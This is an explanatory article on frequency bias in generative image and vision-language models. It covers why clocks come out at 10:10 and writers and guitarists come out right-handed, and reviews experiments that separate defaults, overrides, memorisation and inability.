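# Frequency bias in generative models: clocks at 10:10, right-handed guitarists and other defaults that override instructions

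## What is frequency bias, and when is it an error?

Frequency bias is the tendency of a generative model (a program that produces pictures or text after training on many examples) to produce what was common in its training data even when the input calls for something else. Clocks are the best-known case. If someone requests a photograph of a wall clock showing 2:35, the model may return a sharp, realistic picture of a clock with its hands at 10:10. A request for 6:50 often produces 10:10 too.

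Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested a controlled form of this request on the image models that two commercial platforms offered on 7 October 2026. Each picture had to contain three identical clocks. One version of the prompt described the clocks in detail but mentioned no time, and another added a line with the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every dial under both versions. The pictures look much the same, but only those made from the prompt with the times contain a mistake.

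A clock with hands has to show some time, so the model must choose one when the prompt doesn't. 10:10 is a reasonable choice because watch advertisers have used it for decades, and a person who wants a watch on a marble table is unlikely to object. A model's *default* is what it produces when the prompt leaves a feature open. An *override* is a failure in which the default appears even though the prompt explicitly asks for something else. Models differ greatly in how well they follow such requests. In Cazzaniga's test, two image models drew every requested time, while others produced no fully correct picture from text.

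Kasaei and Rohban (2025) do not accept that defaults are harmless. Their position paper, *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, applies the word "hallucination" to any attribute, object or relation that a model adds without being asked. Their examples include a doctor who is consistently male and a wedding cake that is always white and tiered. They have a point about variety, since a model that fills the same gap in the same way every time imposes one template on all its users. But they too separate unrequested attributes from requested details that a model renders wrongly. The disagreement is therefore about how much to blame a model for its defaults, and the distinction between defaults and overrides still holds.

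### How the models turn input into output

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Its text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the picture. Many of these systems are diffusion models. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) summarises how they are trained and how they work. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts (28 times in the paper's set-up), using the prompt at each step. A different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. A setting called guidance strengthens the prompt's influence but usually reduces variety.

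In a small example of a default from the same work, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a dark green letter for the prompt "capital letter a", which didn't mention colour. Yamamoto and his co-authors trained a second model to answer questions about the finished picture from the internal state of the unfinished one. Its answers about requested content were about equally good early and late in the process, while its answers about content the prompt left open tended to improve as the picture took shape. This suggests, but does not prove, that Stable Diffusion settles many open features while generating the picture.

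Besides diffusion models, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) list autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, and unified models, which handle text and pictures in one system. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, they tested models of several designs on prompts that explicitly describe a result contrary to ordinary experience. Every model scored lower on these than on ordinary prompts.

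A language model works on text alone. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "the dog wagged its", nearly all the probability goes to "tail".

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical failure, in which models asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock often answer "2". A model could reach an answer by recognising the bird and recalling how many legs such birds have, or by finding the legs in the picture and counting them. Both methods give the same number for an ordinary peacock, so a correct answer there does not show whether the model counted.

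These systems all learn a probability distribution from examples. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as one sixth to each face of a fair die. In a language model the outcomes are continuations of a text, and in an image model they are pictures that might go with a caption. The model is not given a definition of a clock or rules for how its hands move, so it learns from regularities in the examples. If most clocks in the photographs show ten past ten, that is a regularity just as the round dial is. Unless captions mention the time, the examples offer little to show that a clock needs a dial but can show other times.

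### What "prior" means

The *prior* is the probability a model assigns to an output before taking the specific instruction into account. The default, by contrast, is an output one can look at, such as a picture or an answer. If the prior for 10:10 is strong, most pictures of clocks will show 10:10 when the prompt doesn't specify a time, and an instruction to show another time is less likely to work.

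For some models, researchers can measure the prior directly. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, defines "prior strength" as the probability that the model gives the usual value when it receives only text and no evidence. For the peacock, researchers would ask about the legs without supplying the picture and record the probability of "2". Users of a commercial image model cannot see these probabilities, but they can estimate the prior by leaving the time out of the prompt, generating many pictures and counting how many show 10:10. Cazzaniga used a prompt without a time for this purpose, and all three clocks showed 10:10 in about two thirds of the images.

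Wang and colleagues call the answer that a learned regularity favours the "prior answer" and the answer that the image supports the "grounded answer". Only cases where the two differ can show which one a model is following. The same applies to drawing, because a model that puts every clock at 10:10 will pass any test in which the requested time is 10:10.

For most current models, the "frequency" in frequency bias is inferred. Wang and colleagues note that the individual models' training frequencies are not available. Cazzaniga considers it plausible that the 10:10 pose comes from the training photographs, but his experiment does not test this. Researchers can measure the behaviour without knowing its cause, but testing whether frequency causes it requires experiments with controlled training data.

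Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, use "default" in a different sense. Their "default images" are pictures from the image generator Midjourney that closely resemble each other across many unrelated prompts, for instance because a prompt contains a term the model does not recognize. A 10:10 clock is a default of only one feature, and the rest of the picture can vary freely.

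### Failures that resemble frequency bias

A model can draw a clock with the wrong time for reasons other than frequency bias. Four are relevant here, and they don't all produce the same errors on the dial.

**Memorisation** is the reproduction of particular training images. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, showed that Stable Diffusion could generate near-copies of pictures from its training set, especially those that appeared there many times. Even with captions from the 350,000 most duplicated training examples, their search produced only 94 confirmed extractions from 175 million generated images, according to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026). A model that had memorised a clock would reproduce the whole photograph, including the maker's name, the reflection on the glass and the wall behind,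 whereas the 10:10 pose appears on wristwatches, wall clocks and twin-bell alarm clocks alike.

Frequency bias is harder to tell apart from memorisation when a model copies only part of a training image. *TACO* (Gu, Wang and Wang, 2026) distinguishes global memorisation, where the model closely reproduces an entire training image, from local memorisation, where a copied part appears in an otherwise varying picture. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) also includes "template" cases, which keep only some of the original's content or structure. A copied dial in new surroundings could therefore pass for frequency bias, so one would have to check whether anything besides the 10:10 pose recurs. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (Jeong and Lee, 2025) gives a further reason to separate frequency bias from memorisation. It studies a neighbouring problem, in which the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" produces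 the castle and hardly ever a coaster. Jeong and Lee link memorisation to duplicated image-caption pairs, and the castle's dominance to training pictures that all look alike. In the older Stable Diffusion models they examined, the dominance was spread over many attention heads (components that relate words to regions of the picture), whereas they describe memorisation as localised in particular heads.

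**Inability** is harder to rule out. A model that cannot draw clocks at all produces warped dials, extra hands or jumbled numerals, and the models that return 10:10 usually draw good clocks. But a model might draw clocks well and still be unable to turn "2:35" into two angles. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, tested four older models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1). They found both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time in fewer than 1% of the clocks, and a strong tendency towards poses such as 10:10. They attribute the errors to language, which they consider an unreliable way to convey exact geometry. On this account, the default appears because the prompt doesn't give the model usable information about where to place the hands.

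The dial looks the same in either case, so telling them apart requires putting the request differently. Cazzaniga attached a drawn diagram of the three dials to the prompt. MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite had produced no fully correct picture out of nine when the prompt gave the times only in digits, but got all nine right with the diagram. These two models can evidently draw the hands in the requested positions, so their failure must arise in translating the words into a drawing. Krea 2 failed all nine times even with the diagram, so some form of inability remains a possible explanation for that model. The word "override" describes the outcome in all these cases without identifying the cause.

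**Misreading an ambiguous prompt** would leave the requested time in the picture in an unintended form. "A clock showing 2:35" could mean a digital display, or a dial with those digits printed on it. In six images from Cazzaniga's pilot run, the model printed the requested time on the clock, for instance in the date window, but still drew the hands at 10:10. If ambiguity were the main problem, a clearer prompt should fix it. Cazzaniga also tried replacing the time in digits with a description of where each hand points (for 2:35, the minute hand "points exactly at the 7"), and found no evidence that this worked better.

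Random error would scatter the hands across the dial. Cazzaniga counted a dial as 10:10 if the minute hand stood between 6 and 14 minutes and the hour hand was close to the 10. A random time on a twelve-hour dial meets that definition about once in ninety tries, so chance cannot explain a large cluster of wrong clocks at 10:10. Other errors produce different times. Swapping the hands turns 2:35 into something like 7:13, an error that Güzelant and colleagues also observed in their clock model during training. In a picture with several clocks, one dial may show the time meant for its neighbour. Errors other than 10:10 are common. When the prompt gave the time in digits, 20 current models produced 309 wrong or unreadable dials, of which 136 stood at 10:10 and 173 did not. A wrong clock is therefore weak evidence of frequency bias until one knows which time it shows.

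### Stereotypes, and why clocks make a better test

Social stereotypes in generated pictures can arise in the same way, when a prompt leaves a feature open and the model fills it with a common value. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, report that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men in the pictures from 65% to 95%, though neither wording mentions gender. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested five open image models with gender-neutral wordings such as "a person", "someone" or "a colleague". Only about 3% of the lawn-mowing pictures that they counted showed women.

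None of these pictures is wrong on its own, because a scientist may be a man. The complaint is about the whole set, and people disagree about whether to judge it against the actual make-up of a profession, an equal split or some other standard. When a prompt explicitly asks for a clock at 2:35, a left-handed guitarist or a dog with five legs, one picture is enough to show an error. Some tolerance is still necessary. Cazzaniga accepted a minute hand within five minutes of the target and an hour hand within 0.6 of an hour. With those limits, two AI readers working separately, without being given the requested times, put 96% of the dials in the main study into the same class.

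## How strongly do image models hold to 10:10?

When a prompt doesn't specify a time, image models set most clocks to 10:10. When it names another time, the share of clocks still set to 10:10 varies widely between models. Cazzaniga's study of October 2026 provides the most detailed evidence. The 10:10 setting is an advertising convention much older than image models.

### Why advertisers set watches to 10:10

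Karim, Lützenkirchen and colleagues (2017) report in *Why Is 10 Past 10 the Default Setting for Clocks and Watches* that watch advertisements in the 1920s and 1930s almost always showed watches set to 8:20, and that 10:10 became common from the 1950s. Scientific American's *Perfectly Timed Advertising* names the Hamilton Watch Company as one of the first to switch, in the 1920s. Both accounts can be true if other watchmakers took a few decades to follow.

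One explanation is composition. In *Why are AI-generated images of clocks always set to 10 past 10?*, Harris, who photographs watches himself, considers 10:10 more symmetrical than the alternatives. At 10:10 the hour hand is 55 degrees to the left of the 12 and the minute hand is 60 degrees to the right, a difference of 5 degrees, compared with 10 degrees at 8:20. The hands also stay clear of the 12, the 3 and the 6, where watchmakers usually put a date window.

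The Scientific American article rejects the related idea that the pose keeps the maker's logo visible. Horizontal hands, as at 9:15, would do that better, yet advertisers have never favoured them. This objection is weaker against the date-window explanation, because at 9:15 the minute hand would lie across a window at the 3.

Another common explanation is that the hands at 10:10 look like a smile and those at 8:20 like a frown. Karim and colleagues tested this by showing 46 people photographs of twenty watches, each set to 10:10, 8:20 and a neutral 11:30, in random order. For each picture, participants rated how they felt by choosing one of five drawn figures, from frowning to smiling. They then rated how likely they were to buy the watch, from -10 to +10.

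People rated watches set to 10:10 as more pleasing than the same watches set to 8:20 or 11:30, and women rated the 10:10 watches higher than men did. Participants were also more willing to buy a watch at 10:10 than one at 11:30. The difference in willingness to buy between 10:10 and 8:20 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and on average people still preferred not to buy any of the watches. When asked afterwards, no participant had noticed that the watches showed only three different times. In a second experiment, 23 people found that 10:10 strongly resembled a smiling face and 8:20 a sad one.

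This only partly supports the smile explanation. If resemblance to a face fully explained the ratings, the frowning 8:20 should have scored below the neutral 11:30, but it did not. Karim and his co-authors also point out that participants rated their pleasure by picking a drawn face, so some may just have picked the face that looked most like the watch. People may also like hands that point upwards, or a setting they have seen many times, although familiarity cannot explain why advertisers gave up 8:20.

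The convention has produced a large stock of product photographs in which the clock hands hardly vary, and for image models this matters more than the reason for the convention.

### How Cazzaniga tested 52 models

Cazzaniga, an independent researcher, ran his main study on Magnific, a commercial platform that offers image models from many companies. The three clocks in each picture were wristwatches, wall clocks or vintage alarm clocks. He chose times that are far from 10:10 and from each other, and he changed their order between rounds so that each time appeared in each position. The description of the clocks, including a short thick hour hand and a long thin minute hand, stayed the same throughout. Only the request about the time changed:

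- **No time.** This is the no-request control, which measures the default itself.
- **Digits.** The prompt gained the line "Times, left to right: 2:35, 6:50, 11:20".
- **Hands in words.** The prompt described where each hand points on the dial. For 2:35, it placed the hour hand between the 2 and the 3, seven twelfths of the way along.
- **Words plus a drawn dial.** Cazzaniga kept the description in words and attached a plain diagram of the three dials, drawn by a script. The prompt told the model to use the diagram only for the angles of the hands and their order.

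The recommendation to describe the hands by visible landmarks comes from SCHEMA, a prompting method Cazzaniga had published earlier in 2026, so he was testing his own advice.

Twenty of the 52 models counted as current, meaning they belonged to the latest generation of their company's line. Each produced nine images per condition (three scenes in three rounds), except that Recraft V4.1 and Mystic 2.5 could not accept the diagram. The 32 older models were tested only with prompts that did not specify a time, and each produced three images. Cazzaniga kept the first image from every request.

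The images were read blind, because someone who knows that a clock should show 2:35 may be inclined to see 2:35. Each image received a random code, and the readers were not told the image model, the condition or the requested times. Two AI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, separately reported where the shorter and longer hands pointed, and fixed rules turned those positions into a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, Gemini 3.8 Flash also read the image, and Cazzaniga decided the cases that remained open. Over the whole project, including a pilot and a replication, Gemini settled 164 of 5,385 dials and Cazzaniga settled 20.

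Vision-language models often misread clocks, and two of them could misread a distorted dial in the same way, so high agreement between them does not guarantee accuracy. No human has yet checked a random sample of the dials on which the models agreed.

The tolerances are fairly generous, especially for the hour hand. At 2:35 the hour hand should be slightly past the midpoint between the 2 and the 3, but image models often put it directly on a numeral. The 0.6-hour limit allows this error, but not an hour hand on the 6 at 6:50, when it should be almost at the 7. An image counted as correct only if all three dials passed and both readers saw exactly three clocks.

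### Results with digits, words and a drawing

Without a requested time, 67% of the images from all 52 models had every clock at 10:10. The share was 62% for the older models and 69% for the current ones, so there is no sign that the default had weakened in the newest generation. These are the results for the current models:

| Condition | Images with all three clocks correct | Images with all three clocks at 10:10 | Single dials at 10:10 |
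|---|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% | 74% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Hands in words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Words plus drawn dial (18 models) | 75% | 2% | 5% |

Writing the time in digits in the prompt cuts the share of dials at 10:10 by two thirds, but two thirds of the images still contain at least one clock showing the wrong time.

Cazzaniga paired images from the same model, scene and round, and left out the two models that could not take the diagram. Among the remaining 18, the drawn dial raised the share of fully correct images by 37 percentage points over digits (95% confidence interval 28 to 45) and by 41 points over words alone (33 to 49). The difference between words and digits was -4 points (-10 to +1). The two wordings may therefore work equally well, and a careful description of the hands is unlikely to be much better than plain digits, which counts against the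 advice in SCHEMA.

These intervals apply only to this set of models. When Cazzaniga resampled whole models to estimate what similar models might do, the interval for the drawn dial over digits widened to 21–54 points.

Under stricter tolerances of 2.5 minutes and 0.3 hours, the share of fully correct images fell to 19% when the time was given in digits, 17% in words and 69% as a drawn dial. Many of the clocks that passed the looser test with digits were therefore only roughly right, while those copied from a drawn dial were mostly accurate.

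Some models also copied the diagram's flat, plain look, and a simpler dial may be easier to draw correctly or easier for the AI readers to read. Cazzaniga suggests further controls, such as the same diagram without hands or a reference in the photographic style of the clock. Until someone runs them, the 37 points measure the combined effect of attaching this picture and adding the description in words, and it is unknown how much of that effect comes from the angles alone.

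Cazzaniga repeated the test on Higgsfield, a second commercial platform, with the 12 current models that both it and Magnific offered and six rounds instead of three. On Higgsfield, 54% of images were fully correct with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawn dial, compared with 52%, 45% and 80% for the same models on Magnific. The drawn dial's gain over digits on Higgsfield was 22 points (15 to 29), smaller than in the main study, partly because several of these models already did well with digits.

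This makes it unlikely that the main result is an accident of one platform or one batch of images. It provides little evidence about other models, since the same 12 were tested. Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Opus as one of the readers, and for 56 of the 845 images it reported measuring the clock hands from the pixels as well as looking at them. Without those images, the gain was 20 points.

### Differences between models

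Hardly any model is close to the 34% average. Eight of the 20 current models produced 59 of the 61 fully correct images with digits, and eleven produced none. The table shows twelve of the 20 on Magnific. Its first column gives the number of dials at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, and the other columns give the number of images with all three clocks correct.

| Model | No time: dials at 10:10 (of 27) | Digits (of 9) | Words (of 9) | Drawn dial (of 9) |
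|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 27 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.3 Image | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Pro | 27 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
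| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two GPT 2.5 models drew every requested time from text alone, and did so again in all 18 images per condition on Higgsfield. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 set every dial to 10:10, whether the prompt gave the time in digits, in words or not at all.

A model can have a strong default and still follow instructions that contradict it. Seedream 5 Pro put 24 of 27 dials at 10:10 when the prompt left the time open, yet it drew all nine images correctly when the prompt gave the times in digits. Ideogram 4.5 seldom defaulted to 10:10 (2 of 54 dials on Higgsfield), but it never produced a fully correct image from text on either platform. A strong pull towards 10:10 probably doesn't explain this; more plausibly, the model has difficulty turning a time into hand positions. With the diagram attached, it got 17 of 18 images right on Higgsfield.

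With nine or 18 images per condition, the counts for individual models are rough. Flux.3 Image got 7 of 9 right with the drawn dial on Magnific but only 8 of 18 on Higgsfield. The extremes, such as 27 dials out of 27, are more reliable than the order of the models in between. Neither platform discloses the exact model versions or whether and how it changes a prompt before passing it to the model, so each result applies to the model as that platform offered it on 7 October 2026.

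### What the wrong clocks look like

Cazzaniga classified every dial. With digits, 43% of the dials were correct and 25% stood at 10:10. That 25% is a *bias rate*, the share of all answers that wrongly give the common case. Another 5% had the hands swapped, 3% had them overlapping, and 1% showed the time meant for another clock in the picture. About 1% were unreadable, and the remaining 23% were wrong in other ways.

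Most of the bias comes from three models, Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5, which produced 81 of the 136 dials that stood at 10:10 with digits. In the other 17 models the bias rate was about 12%, and other errors were far more common than 10:10.

Describing the hands in words changed the results slightly. The bias rate fell to 22%, but swapped hands rose from 5% to 8%, perhaps because a longer description gives the model more positions to assign to the wrong hand. The drawn dial reduced both kinds of failure. With it, 5% of dials showed 10:10 and 9% had other errors, so it seems to help with geometry in general as well as with the 10:10 default.

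In the pilot, Cazzaniga ran an earlier version of the digits prompt once on all 52 models. Of the 152 images he could score, 18% were fully correct and 41% had every clock at 10:10. Twelve models set all nine of their dials to 10:10. In one picture from Seedream 4 4K, the three watches have date windows that read 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in the right order, but all three pairs of hands show 10:10.

Such a picture rules out the explanation that the requested times were lost between the prompt and the image, since each time is written on the right watch. Cazzaniga concludes that the model understood the time as a string of characters but did not turn it into hand positions. "Understood" may be too strong, because copying "2:35" into a small window requires no knowledge of what a dial looks like at 2:35. The picture is equally compatible with a model that could place the hands correctly but has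 too strong a prior for 10:10 and with one that never learned to connect those digits with the angles of the hands. The pilot produced only six such images, from a prompt that Cazzaniga later revised because some of its constraints contradicted each other.

### Other measurements, and the link to the photographs

Güzelant and colleagues reported the only later result on drawn clocks in November 2026. Although the requested times varied, 10:10 made up between 26% (Flux.1) and 48% (Flux.2) of the readable clocks from each of four models. The Flux.2 figure is well below the 100% that Cazzaniga found for Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro, but the percentages are not comparable because the two studies used different prompts and do not name the same variant of Flux.2.

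*A Cognitive-Inspired Algorithm for Mitigating Temporal Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Watch Images* (Mohammed, Safar and AlRashid Agha, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, showed 10:10 in 89% of images despite requests for other times. The high share is plausible for a model of that age, but it needs independent confirmation. The paper describes its method loosely, with components such as "quantum amplification", and its accuracy score gives so much credit to wrong times that the same model still gets 0.634 out of 1.

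None of these studies tested whether advertising photographs cause the default. If they do, the default should be weaker for clocks that people photograph for other reasons, such as a clock tower in a city view or a grandfather clock behind a wedding couple. Harris noticed something like this in a short, informal trial of the image generator Adobe Firefly. Watches came out at 10:10 much more often than clocks, though he gave no counts. Cazzaniga's scenes are weak evidence of the same pattern. With digits, 28% of the wristwatch images were fully correct, against 32% for alarm clocks and 42% for wall clocks, but a small watch face may also be harder to draw.

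Photographs are unlikely to be the only influence. On Magnific, the older models listed as GPT and GPT 1 HQ set all nine of their dials to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, while GPT 1.5 set none to 10:10 and GPT 2 set four. Three images per model is thin evidence, but advertisers did not change their habits between those releases, so the difference probably comes from something else in how the developers built or trained the later models.

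## Why do left-handed guitarists and writers come out right-handed?

A model that draws the wrong time may be unable to turn "2:35" into two angles, but a mirrored picture of a right-handed guitarist is enough to show a left-handed one. Pictures of left-handed guitarists are also much rarer, so frequency is the obvious explanation when a model draws the wrong hand. But the evidence is thinner than for clocks, because most of it is single pictures that somebody posted or published.

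### What a correct picture looks like

A right-handed guitarist presses the strings against the neck with the left hand and strums with the right. A left-handed player does the reverse, so the neck points to the player's right. If the player faces the camera, it points to the left edge of the picture.

A left-handed guitar is a mirror image of a right-handed one. The control knobs change sides, and the strings are in reverse order, so the thickest string is still on top when a left-handed player holds the guitar.

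A model can therefore get the picture partly right. It may mirror the guitar but not the player's hands, or swap the hands but keep a right-handed guitar. Both put the knobs on the upper edge of the guitar's body. It may also change nothing and draw an ordinary right-handed player. Some left-handed players use right-handed guitars, as Jimi Hendrix did with the strings reversed, so swapping only the hands is an error only if the prompt also asks for a left-handed guitar.

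The phrase "left-handed guitarist" is ambiguous. Mark Knopfler is left-handed but plays right-handed, so an accurate picture of him would match the phrase but not what most users want. "Playing left-handed, with the right hand on the neck" is clearer. Writing is simpler because pens have no left-handed version, and only the hand holding the pen matters.

### User reports and a speech in Paris

In *Why can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people describe failed attempts to generate images of left-handed guitarists and writers. One user uploaded photographs of famous left-handers, including Barack Obama, holding pens, but ChatGPT still drew them as right-handed.

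India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, brought the writing example to a much larger audience at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the official text on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, he said that an app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand "will most likely draw someone writing with their Right hand" because right-handed writing dominates the training data.

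Journalists tried it at once. PetaPixel's *Indian Prime Minister Says AI Can’t Generate Images of Left-Handed People Writing* reports one picture from DALL-E (then ChatGPT's image generator), one from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and four from Grok, all showing right-handed people. *AI Can Reimagine the World—Just Not for Left-Handed People*, from the Indian outlet BOOM, describes failed attempts to get a left-handed writer from Meta AI and ChatGPT.

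Six pictures are too few to support PetaPixel's conclusion that image generators will not make pictures of left-handed people, and Modi had only said "most likely". If a model drew the requested hand 30% of the time, a set of four pictures would still show only right-handed writers about a quarter of the time.

These results are also out of date. IBTimes UK reports in *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes 94% of the Time* that OpenAI made GPT-4o image generation the default in ChatGPT on 10 April 2025 and launched ChatGPT Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026.

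The same article reports that GPT-4 rewrote short requests before passing them to DALL-E 3, without showing users the new wording. For "A dairy farm", the rewritten prompt produced cows on pasture every time. When researchers suppressed the rewriting, 60% of the dairy pictures showed cows indoors. A rewrite could also have dropped the word "left" or made it less prominent by adding other details, so some of the right-handed writers in the early ChatGPT failures may have come from prompts that no longer clearly specified a left-handed one.

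### The mirror argument

Mirroring a photograph of a right-handed guitarist gives a valid picture of a left-handed guitarist with a left-handed guitar. Only lettering shows that the picture was flipped, such as the maker's name on the guitar or, in a photograph of a writer, the words on the page. Neither picture is inherently harder to draw, because the fingers, the shadows and the way the hands cover the strings are equally complicated in both. So if a model can draw only one of them, the cause must be in its training examples or in how it connects words to pictures.

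Newer models can draw a violinist in the usual right-handed position. Tom's Guide (*I tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs. Nano Banana*, 2026) asked for a violinist with the left hand pressing the strings and the right hand drawing the bow, and judged both models' hands believable. The test doesn't show whether either model would follow a request for a left-handed violinist, though by the mirror argument that image would be no more complicated to draw.

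The argument applies only if the model can draw a left-handed guitarist. A model has no built-in rule that a mirrored guitarist is still a guitarist, so it may have to learn both orientations from examples. If its training data contains very few left-handed players, it may be unable to draw one at all. Frequency would still be the cause, but there would be no left-handed version for the default to override.

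With clocks, attaching a drawing of the dials helped to separate these cases. The forum user's photographs of famous left-handers were a crude version of the same check, and they did not help. But this is a single undated report, and a portrait of a known person contains much more information than which hand to use.

### How rare left-handed pictures are

Roughly 10% of people are left-handed, according to SciTechDaily's *100 Years of Data Shatter the “Creative Lefty” Myth* (2025), a Cornell University text about a review of research on handedness and creativity. The share depends on how left-handedness is defined. *Handedness in twins*, a set of meta-analyses covering 189,422 people, counts mixed-handed people separately.

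The share could be higher or lower among guitarists. The Cornell text describes left-handers as overrepresented in music, but some of them play right-handed, as Knopfler does.

A model is affected by the share of left-handers in its training pictures, and the only check of that share is informal. PetaPixel searched Google Images and the stock-photo site Shutterstock for people writing and found no left-handers, but it didn't report how many pictures it looked at. If photographs matched the population, a set of thirty would include no left-handers about 4% of the time, so a long search that found none would suggest that left-handers are rarer in stock photographs than in the population.

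Some newly made training data also favors the right hand. *IM-ENGINE* (2026), a system that edits pictures to produce training data for robots, accepts prompts that specify a left hand, but its main experiments mostly use right-hand grasps.

Captions make the problem worse. Himanshu Pandey, a researcher BOOM interviewed, says the datasets often overlook whether a person is left- or right-handed. This is plausible, because people write captions to say who is in a picture and what is happening. A caption for a photograph of Hendrix on stage would give his name and perhaps the concert, but would rarely mention which hand he strums with.

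Suppose 10% of photographed guitarists play left-handed and 1% of their captions mention it. Only one guitarist picture in a thousand would then pair the words "left-handed" with a left-handed pose. But "left hand" probably appears quite often in descriptions of right-handed players, such as the violin prompt from Tom's Guide, because they fret with that hand. A model trained on such captions could associate "left hand" near a guitar with the ordinary pose.

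### Whose left?

When a person faces the camera, their left hand is on the right side of the picture. "The left hand" in a caption may therefore mean the person's own left hand or the hand on the viewer's left.

In pictures taken from a person's own viewpoint, such as with a head-mounted camera, the two meanings of "left" usually agree. *Learning Egocentric In-Hand Object Segmentation through Weak Supervision from Human Narrations* (2025) relies on this. Its hand detector labels any hand in the left half of the frame as the left hand and any hand in the right half as the right. If it finds two hands, it labels the one further left as the left hand. With this rule, the detector reached a mean average precision (a detection score, here out of 100) of 85.5 on a benchmark of such pictures. The same rule would usually name the wrong hand for a guitarist facing the camera.

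Models that read pictures can also confuse the viewer's left with the left of the person pictured. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, quotes Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking's written reasoning about a picture of someone with both hands raised. The reasoning switches between the two before settling on the person's left.

An image model that had learned "left" as the viewer's left would put the pen on the left side of the picture. If the writer faces the camera, the pen is then in the writer's right hand, which is also what frequency bias predicts. Prompting for the right hand as well would help to distinguish the two explanations. A model that mixes up the viewpoints should then draw a left-handed writer, while a model with a strong prior for right-handed writing should draw a right-handed writer for both prompts. Neither PetaPixel nor BOOM reports this comparison. The mix-up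 explains failures with "left hand" better than failures with "left-handed", because whether a person is left-handed doesn't depend on the viewer's position.

### Training on flipped pictures

Developers sometimes flip training pictures at random, an easy way to get more varied examples. This is harmless for most subjects, but it changes what a model can learn about hands.

If a share *p* of the guitarists in the original pictures play left-handed and the developers flip each picture with probability one half, the left-handed share becomes ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is always one half. The model would be trained on as many left-handed players as right-handed ones, however rare left-handed players were in the original pictures.

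Flipping also makes some captions wrong. Unless the developers change the words to match, half the pictures captioned "left-handed guitarist" will show a right-handed one. The caption then no longer indicates which hand the guitarist uses, so a model that learned these examples perfectly would draw left-handed players half the time, whatever the prompt said. Developers would avoid this by not flipping images whose captions mention left or right.

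Modi's explanation therefore only works for models whose developers did not flip their pictures throughout training. His claim is also about most pictures, whereas a model trained on random flips should show the correct hand in about half of them. If the generators that PetaPixel tried had been trained this way, the chance of getting six right-handed writers out of six would have been one in 64.

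Some newer models were probably not trained on randomly flipped pictures throughout, judging by the clocks they draw. A flipped picture of a clock at 10:10 shows 1:50 with backward numerals, so a model trained on random flips should draw many clocks at 1:50. Several of the models that Cazzaniga tested instead set every clock to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. Their developers could still have flipped pictures early in training and corrected the effect later. Readable lettering is a similar hint, since flipped pictures contain mirrored words.

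### An experiment with no hand specified

Handedness became the subject of a controlled experiment in November 2026. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one AI model looks for patterns in another's behaviour. It proposes a pattern, writes prompts to test it and applies a statistical test chosen in advance to limit the share of reported patterns that are false. When the researchers let AI agents report patterns on judgement alone, they estimated that at least 40% of the reported patterns were false. This estimate is also a reason for caution about the 2025 result on right-handed writers, which came from a few prompts and no statistical test.

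In the handedness task, Gemini 3.8 Flash investigated the image model Gemini 3.1 Flash Image using up to 400 pictures per method. The prompts asked for people writing, throwing, eating or playing instruments, without saying which hand to use. For each picture, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to classify the person as mainly using the left hand, mainly using the right hand, or unclassifiable. Its instructions suggested testing whether left-handed people appeared less than 10% of the time, which is roughly their share of the population.

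Madras and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image drew right-handed actions significantly more often in sports, such as pitching a baseball, than in everyday tasks, such as writing notes or peeling fruit. The pattern held in a separate check on new prompts, which used 100 pictures by default. The researchers don't give the two rates, so the difference could be between 99% and 90% or between 70% and 40%.

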